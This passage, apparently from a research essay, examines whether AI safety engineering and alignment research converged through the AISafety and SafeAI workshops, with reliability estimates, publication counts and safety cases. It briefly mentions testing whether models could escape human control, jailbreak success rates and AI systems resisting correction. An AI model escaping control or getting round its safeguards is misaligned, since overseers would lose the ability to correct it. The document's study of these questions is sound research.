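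Their example was a driverless industrial vehicle that must recognise when a person is giving way to it. The target might be that it wrongly detects this signal in at most one of N cases. Tests on fresh, representative data can support that claim at a chosen level of statistical confidence. Development records support the second claim, for example by showing that developers kept searching for better model settings until the gains levelled off.

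Neither claim is enough alone. A traffic-sign classifier that misses one stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can build and still be too dangerous for a driverless car. A developer who has met the target may still have ignored a cheap improvement. The group conceded that critics could attack both claims, because engineers had little experience of which measures work best for AI. They recommended collecting data from systems in use to strengthen the argument over time.

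### Estimating reliability in use

A numerical target is useful only if engineers can estimate whether a system meets it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed a method that uses the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system will meet in use. They divided the possible inputs into small regions, estimated the failure rate in each and weighted it by how often inputs from that region would occur:

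failure probability = Σ (weight of region × failure rate in region)

Suppose a classifier has three regions of inputs.

| Region | Weight | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| Less common | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |
| Rare | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | **0.0077** |

The classifier will fail on about 77 inputs in 10,000, and nearly two-thirds of those failures come from the rarest region. The failure rate also depends on where people use the classifier. If rare inputs became twice as common and common ones fell to 60% of the total, the same classifier would fail on about 126 inputs in 10,000.

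Zhao and colleagues estimated the weights from how densely the data filled each region. They estimated each region's failure rate by testing the classifier on many random inputs within it. Because nobody had labelled these inputs, they made each region smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels, so that a single label should be right for the whole region.

They first tried this on a simple problem from Siemens Mobility, in which a classifier sorts points on a square. With 62,500 regions, they estimated a failure probability of 0.0049, well below the 0.018 error rate on an ordinary test set. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the estimate was 0.234, compared with an ordinary error rate of 0.085. Small changes to a photograph often made that classifier fail, and ordinary tests do not include such changes.

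The photograph result is given to three decimal places but is much less certain than that. Zhao and colleagues gave no confidence bound for the image results. They also tested only the 23,000 most probable regions of a compressed version of the data, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Testing even those one after another would take about 43 hours, at nearly seven seconds each.

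Two of their assumptions matter for any application. The first is that the existing data represent real use, although developers often collect training data with equal numbers from each category. Zhao and colleagues suggested using unlabelled data from operation instead, which are easier to obtain. The second is that the classifier's majority answer is correct in regions with no data. If the classifier is wrong almost everywhere in such a region, the method will record it as reliable there. Zhao and colleagues called this a strong assumption and suggested that people might have to label inputs from such regions. A follow-up from that December, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), linked reliability estimates to the safety argument for a larger system.

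### When the requirement is wrong

Zhao and colleagues' estimate, even if perfect, would depend on the designers having chosen the right labels. If the designers of a driverless car labelled people pushing bicycles as cyclists, the car would expect them to move at cycling speed. It would be dangerous even if its classifier reproduced those labels almost without error. Turner and colleagues, by contrast, assume that designers will get the objective wrong at first, and try to keep the agent from doing anything that would make a later correction useless.

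The two approaches differ mainly in that safety engineers seek evidence that a system meets a stated requirement, while alignment researchers ask what happens when the requirement is wrong.

Hazard analysis is a counterexample, since engineers use it to find missing requirements, and a good analysis might well catch the mistake about bicycles. Engineers also know that machine learning makes this harder. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), which proposes a method for building assurance cases, gives the lack of concrete specifications as one reason convincing evidence is hard to produce.

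Alignment researchers test their methods against stated requirements. Krakovna and colleagues scored their agents on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, and Turner and colleagues deducted two points for each side effect they had defined in advance. Lindner and colleagues pointed out that a penalty with the right weight can replace a fixed limit, because an agent that maximises the penalised reward then behaves the same as one that maximises the original reward within that limit. An engineer could treat such a limit as an ordinary requirement and test whether the agent keeps to it.

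The two approaches therefore differ mainly in how they handle requirements that nobody has thought of yet. Engineers try to find these requirements and write them down, before release if possible and otherwise from experience in use. A side-effect penalty is meant to limit the damage from any that are still missing. Neither method can replace the other, because passing five gridworld tests does not give an engineer a failure rate, and a low failure rate does not account for harms that the engineer did not count as failures. But each can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant, a hazard analysis would have identified the toxic waste products, which is the information the penalty lacked.

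## Whether the two fields came closer

The evidence is consistent with three interpretations. The most favourable is that the workshops brought the fields together, with safety engineers and alignment researchers debating each other's papers and AI companies now using methods from safety engineering in their plans for their most advanced models. A more sceptical interpretation is that the organisers brought the two communities to the same event, but each mostly carried on with its own work. The third is that the workshops helped early on and then lost people to other venues. Nobody is known to have argued for any of these in print, and more than one could be partly true.

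### Who took part

SafeAI was probably the larger workshop. For 2021 it received 44 submissions and accepted 13 as full papers, 11 as posters and one as a talk, according to Espinoza and colleagues. For 2023 it received 48 and accepted 17 as full papers and 11 as posters, according to Pedroza, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)*.

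AISafety received 11 submissions in 2024 and accepted eight, according to that year's preface by Pedroza and colleagues. That is few even for an IJCAI workshop. IJCAI's *Accepted Workshops* (2022) lists a workshop on preference handling whose organisers expected 20 to 30 submissions.

The low submission figure came as interest in AI safety was rising. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) traces the current worldwide interest to the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022. However, that submission figure is the only one known for AISafety, and a meeting in Jeju may attract fewer people than one in Washington. The number of published papers also fell, from 21 in 2019 to nine in 2023, but by then authors could keep their papers out of the proceedings. No attendance figures are known for either series.

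The reviewers and speakers give a better idea of which community stayed. SafeAI's 2021 programme committee included Krakovna of DeepMind, the Berkeley professor and alignment researcher Stuart Russell, and Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, along with engineers from Airbus, Renault and Nvidia. Krakovna, Russell and Nitzberg were not on AISafety's 2024 committee, which still had many members from companies such as Audi, BMW and Thales.

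SafeAI 2023 had invited speakers from both fields. Russell, Nitzberg and the AI researcher Song-Chun Zhu held a panel on artificial general intelligence and alignment, and Vincent Conitzer spoke about cooperative AI. Engineers from Thales, the car-parts maker Valeo and CEA had a separate panel on Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI, and a speaker from Siemens described work on driverless regional trains. The programme was balanced, but neither panel included both alignment researchers and engineers. At AISafety 2024, the two keynotes were about certifying AI in aviation and about Confiance.ai, and the other invited talk was about policy.

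### What they published

Neither the organisers nor dblp sort the papers by field, so the count below is a new one, based on titles alone. A title counts as:

- **alignment** if it concerns a system's goals or values, people's preferences, side effects, or control over systems that might resist correction or modify themselves;
- **safety engineering** if it concerns requirements, testing, verification, monitoring, reliability or assurance;
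- **robustness** if it concerns how models cope with unfamiliar, corrupted or deliberately misleading inputs, including how well they estimate their own uncertainty;
- **other** if it fits none of these, as with fairness, privacy and most work on safe reinforcement learning.

The titles come from dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*, dblp's list for 2020, dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021*, dblp's *AISafety/SafeRL@IJCAI 2023* and the 2024 preface.

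| AISafety edition | Alignment | Safety engineering | Robustness | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 21 |
| 2020 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 2021 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 18 |
| 2023 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 2024 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| **Total** | **11** | **17** | **23** | **21** | **72** |

The table omits the 2022 edition, but that year's session headings fit the pattern. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (AISafety 2022)* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022) has six headings, which cover ethics, safety assessment, safety-critical systems, robustness and accuracy, and none mentions alignment.

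Some titles could be classified differently. McDermid and Jia's collaborative model is about both fields but counts here as safety engineering. Two 2019 papers, on corruption in decision processes and on "empathic" learning, may well be alignment research. If so, the later fall was steeper than the table shows. The only 2023 paper with "alignment" in its title is about complying with the European Union's AI Act, so it counts as "other".

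The largest fall came between 2019 and 2020, well before the workshop shrank. The 2019 edition had two papers from DeepMind, the one on relative reachability and another that used causal diagrams to compare proposals for safe artificial general intelligence. None of their six authors published in the later editions counted here. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville co-wrote both of the 2021 alignment papers and argued in one of them that AI cannot be controlled.

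None of AISafety's eight papers in 2024 was on alignment, but this does not show that the workshop differed from SafeAI the year before. At SafeAI 2023, two of the 28 titles were on alignment, both about learning rewards. If each of the eight AISafety papers had had the same 2-in-28 chance of being on alignment, the chance of having none would have been about 55%, or (26/28)^8. At the 2019 rate of one in three, it would have been only about 4%, so alignment had clearly declined since 2019.

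SafeAI's alignment share also fell, but more gradually. By the same rule, four of the 22 titles in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* count as alignment, compared with three of 24 in the 2021 programme and two of 26 in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2022*.

Robustness was the largest named category at AISafety, while the two fields that the organisers hoped to join together supplied only 28 of the 72 papers. Robustness may have drawn so many papers because it matters to both fields. An engineer needs a car's camera to work in fog, and an alignment researcher needs a system to behave well in situations that were not in its training. But most researchers who study misleading images belong to neither community, so a programme with many robustness papers did not necessarily bring the two fields closer.

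The workshop's own descriptions are also an unreliable guide to what it published. The 2024 preface mentions "a particular focus on Reinforcement Learning techniques", but none of the eight paper titles refers to reinforcement learning. The phrase may be left over from the previous year's joint edition with Safe RL. AISafety (2024) warned in its call for papers that generative AI might compromise human values with harmful or untruthful responses. The session on generative AI had two papers, one on detecting unusual text and one on detecting text written by AI. Judging by their titles, neither is about making a model's answers less harmful or more truthful.

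### Whether contact led to joint work

The clearest technical combination is the 2021 reliability method by Zhao and colleagues, who included machine learning researchers and Banks of the British defence laboratory. It joined safety engineering to robustness but did not involve alignment.

Examples that involve alignment are harder to find. Leon Kester, of the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, co-wrote a paper on value alignment for AISafety 2019. At SafeAI 2021, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh presented experiments on side effects. Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped organise the 2019 workshop where Krakovna's and Turner's groups presented their penalties, and may have got the idea there or, just as easily, from reading the papers. A J. Burden co-wrote a 2021 journal article on machine learning for sepsis treatment with Jia, McDermid and Habli. If this is John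 Burden, he has worked with both communities, though nothing links that collaboration to the workshops.

The way the organisers grouped papers did not help bring the fields together. In 2019 the AISafety organisers put both DeepMind papers and Turner's in a session on reinforcement learning, and the next session was about autonomous vehicles. This made a coherent discussion easier, but left it to the discussants and the audience to connect the two fields. Some sessions were more mixed. At SafeAI 2023, a paper by Freedman, Russell and others on learning rewards from several teachers was in the same session as one on detecting when a system's data have drifted.

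Few accounts by participants exist. The most direct is McDermid and Jia's complaint in 2020 that such events did not bring about a meeting of minds, but each workshop had met only once or twice by then. No transcripts or summaries of the debates are known. The debates may have changed how people thought without leading to joint papers, in which case the proceedings would not show it.

### Upstream and downstream safety

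McDermid returned to the subject in January 2025 with Jia and Habli, his co-authors on the invited paper at AISafety 2019. They still described two communities, which they now called "upstream" and "downstream". Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system where people will use it. Upstream safety concerns general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, before anyone has chosen a use for them. Its practitioners test whether a model could, for example, escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. Upstream safety overlaps with alignment but is broader, since it includes deliberate misuse.

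McDermid and colleagues pointed out that safety requirements depend heavily on context. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force, because frail people may move unpredictably near it. In a factory, the people most at risk may be the maintenance staff, who need a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. A test of the robot's general abilities would not reveal either requirement. Success rates for attempts to get round a language model's safeguards can reach tens of percent. Safety engineers usually accept only much lower failure rates, but whether such a rate is acceptable also depends on what the model is for.

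McDermid and colleagues mainly proposed turning the general problems that alignment researchers study into prompts for hazard analysis. In an established method called HAZOP, engineers review a design using guidewords such as "omission" and "too much", and ask what would happen if, say, a valve delivered too much of a chemical. McDermid and colleagues suggested adding classes of deviation drawn from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One is distributional shift, where the conditions of use differ from those in training. For a driverless car that moves from Germany to France, engineers would ask whether the road signs differ, whether the same sign means the same thing, and whether it is the same size, since a smaller sign is visible only from closer up. McDermid and colleagues called this a research issue and did not test it.

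Researchers on advanced AI had suggested that a developer might eventually rely on a trusted AI adviser's judgement that a new model is safe. McDermid and colleagues also objected that this is prone to common mode failure, an engineering term for two components failing in the same way at the same time. If the adviser and the model learned from the same data, the adviser might miss the flaw it was supposed to find. An aircraft designer would raise the same objection to two backup computers running identical software. The objection gives alignment researchers something specific from safety engineering, which is the sort of exchange the workshops' organisers had hoped for.

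But the paper is poor evidence that the workshops brought the two fields closer. None of its 34 references is to an AISafety or SafeAI paper, not even McDermid and Jia's own from 2020. One idea does seem to have carried over from that earlier paper, whose model had a system layer above a machine learning layer. The 2025 paper sketches an assurance case in which an argument about a general-purpose model supports an argument about the system that uses it. This looks like the same authors developing their own thinking. McDermid and colleagues also concluded that upstream safety could feed into downstream safety but would remain a separate field.

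### Safety cases and shared people

Safety cases, another name for assurance cases, are the best evidence that the two fields have moved closer. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed that developers of the most capable models should write them, for their own decisions and for regulators. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a survey of researchers' views, reports that Anthropic and DeepMind have committed to making them. The experts surveyed disagreed about whether safety cases would make such models much safer.

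No evidence is known that links this to AISafety 2019, where McDermid's invited paper on assurance was on the same programme as DeepMind's work. A simpler explanation is that anyone looking for a way to justify a dangerous technology could have found safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, where, as Buhl and colleagues point out, they were already common. The exchange between the two fields may also still be at an early stage. Habli has since co-written a paper on the foundations of such cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still calls the debate "nascent".

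Several people from the workshops reappear in later attempts to set priorities for the field. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists Mallah and Ó hÉigeartaigh as contributors. Russell sat on its planning committee, and Stephen Casper, who had a paper at SafeAI 2023, was one of its writing coordinators. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists McDermid, Russell, Conitzer and Casper.

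The Singapore document also combines ideas from the two fields. Its section on development follows what Song and colleagues call "the classic safety engineering framework": specify the desired behaviour, design a system to meet the specification, and verify that it does. Alignment research fits into that sequence, and the glossary defines alignment alongside validation and assurance. At least in writing, this is close to what the organisers of the AI Safety Landscape wanted.

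The overlap in people does not show that the workshops influenced the document. The planning committee wrote a consultation draft, and more than 100 participants then discussed it at a conference in April 2025. Mallah was one of many contributors, and the document does not credit any particular part to him. Its list of the research agendas it draws on does not include the Landscape or CLAIS. People as prominent as Russell would probably have taken part even if SafeAI had not existed.

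The terminology problem was also still unsolved. The organisers had hoped to agree on terms in 2019. Six years later, Song and colleagues, a much larger group with government support, found that researchers used "non-equivalent definitions and classification schemes", and said that their glossary only explained how they themselves used the terms.

### Other venues

Each community also had its own meetings. Safety engineers could go to WAISE, a workshop on AI safety engineering held with SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. Its call for papers (WAISE, 2022) lists Castillo-Effen among the organisers, along with researchers from York and CEA, and promises at least three reviewers per paper, slightly more than AISafety promised. WAISE therefore offered engineers much the same people and a more specialised audience.

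Alignment researchers could also present their work at the large machine learning conferences. *Next Generation of AI Safety*, a workshop at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), included a contribution by Russell, Anca Dragan and three others. AISafety had no titles on alignment that summer. Dragan had co-written the paper on choice sets for AISafety 2020, and Russell had published at SafeAI in 2023. Two authors are too few to establish that alignment researchers were leaving the joint workshops, but their example shows that people who had supported those workshops had another venue for their work.

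AISafety also faced competition from other workshops at IJCAI. In 2022 these included workshops on safe reinforcement learning, the harmful effects of AI, explainable AI, autonomous driving, reliable robots and trustworthy federated learning (training a shared model without pooling everyone's data). Han Yu, who had co-edited the first AISafety volume, was among the organisers of the federated learning workshop. An author with a paper on any of these subjects could find a more expert audience at the workshop devoted to it.

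These venues could replace AISafety as a place to publish, but they were less suited to bringing the two fields together. WAISE gave alignment researchers little reason to attend, and few safety engineers would look for certification advice at a machine learning conference. AISafety might have made more use of group discussion, as a small workshop on autonomous systems did. *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) describes a one-day meeting in Dublin, where 30 participants from ten countries split into three groups to discuss the same main issues, using questions prepared in advance. The organisers published a summary of the discussions alongside six research papers. AISafety also had guiding questions, but it used them mainly to solicit papers, and its proceedings do not record what safety engineers and alignment researchers said to each other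 about them.
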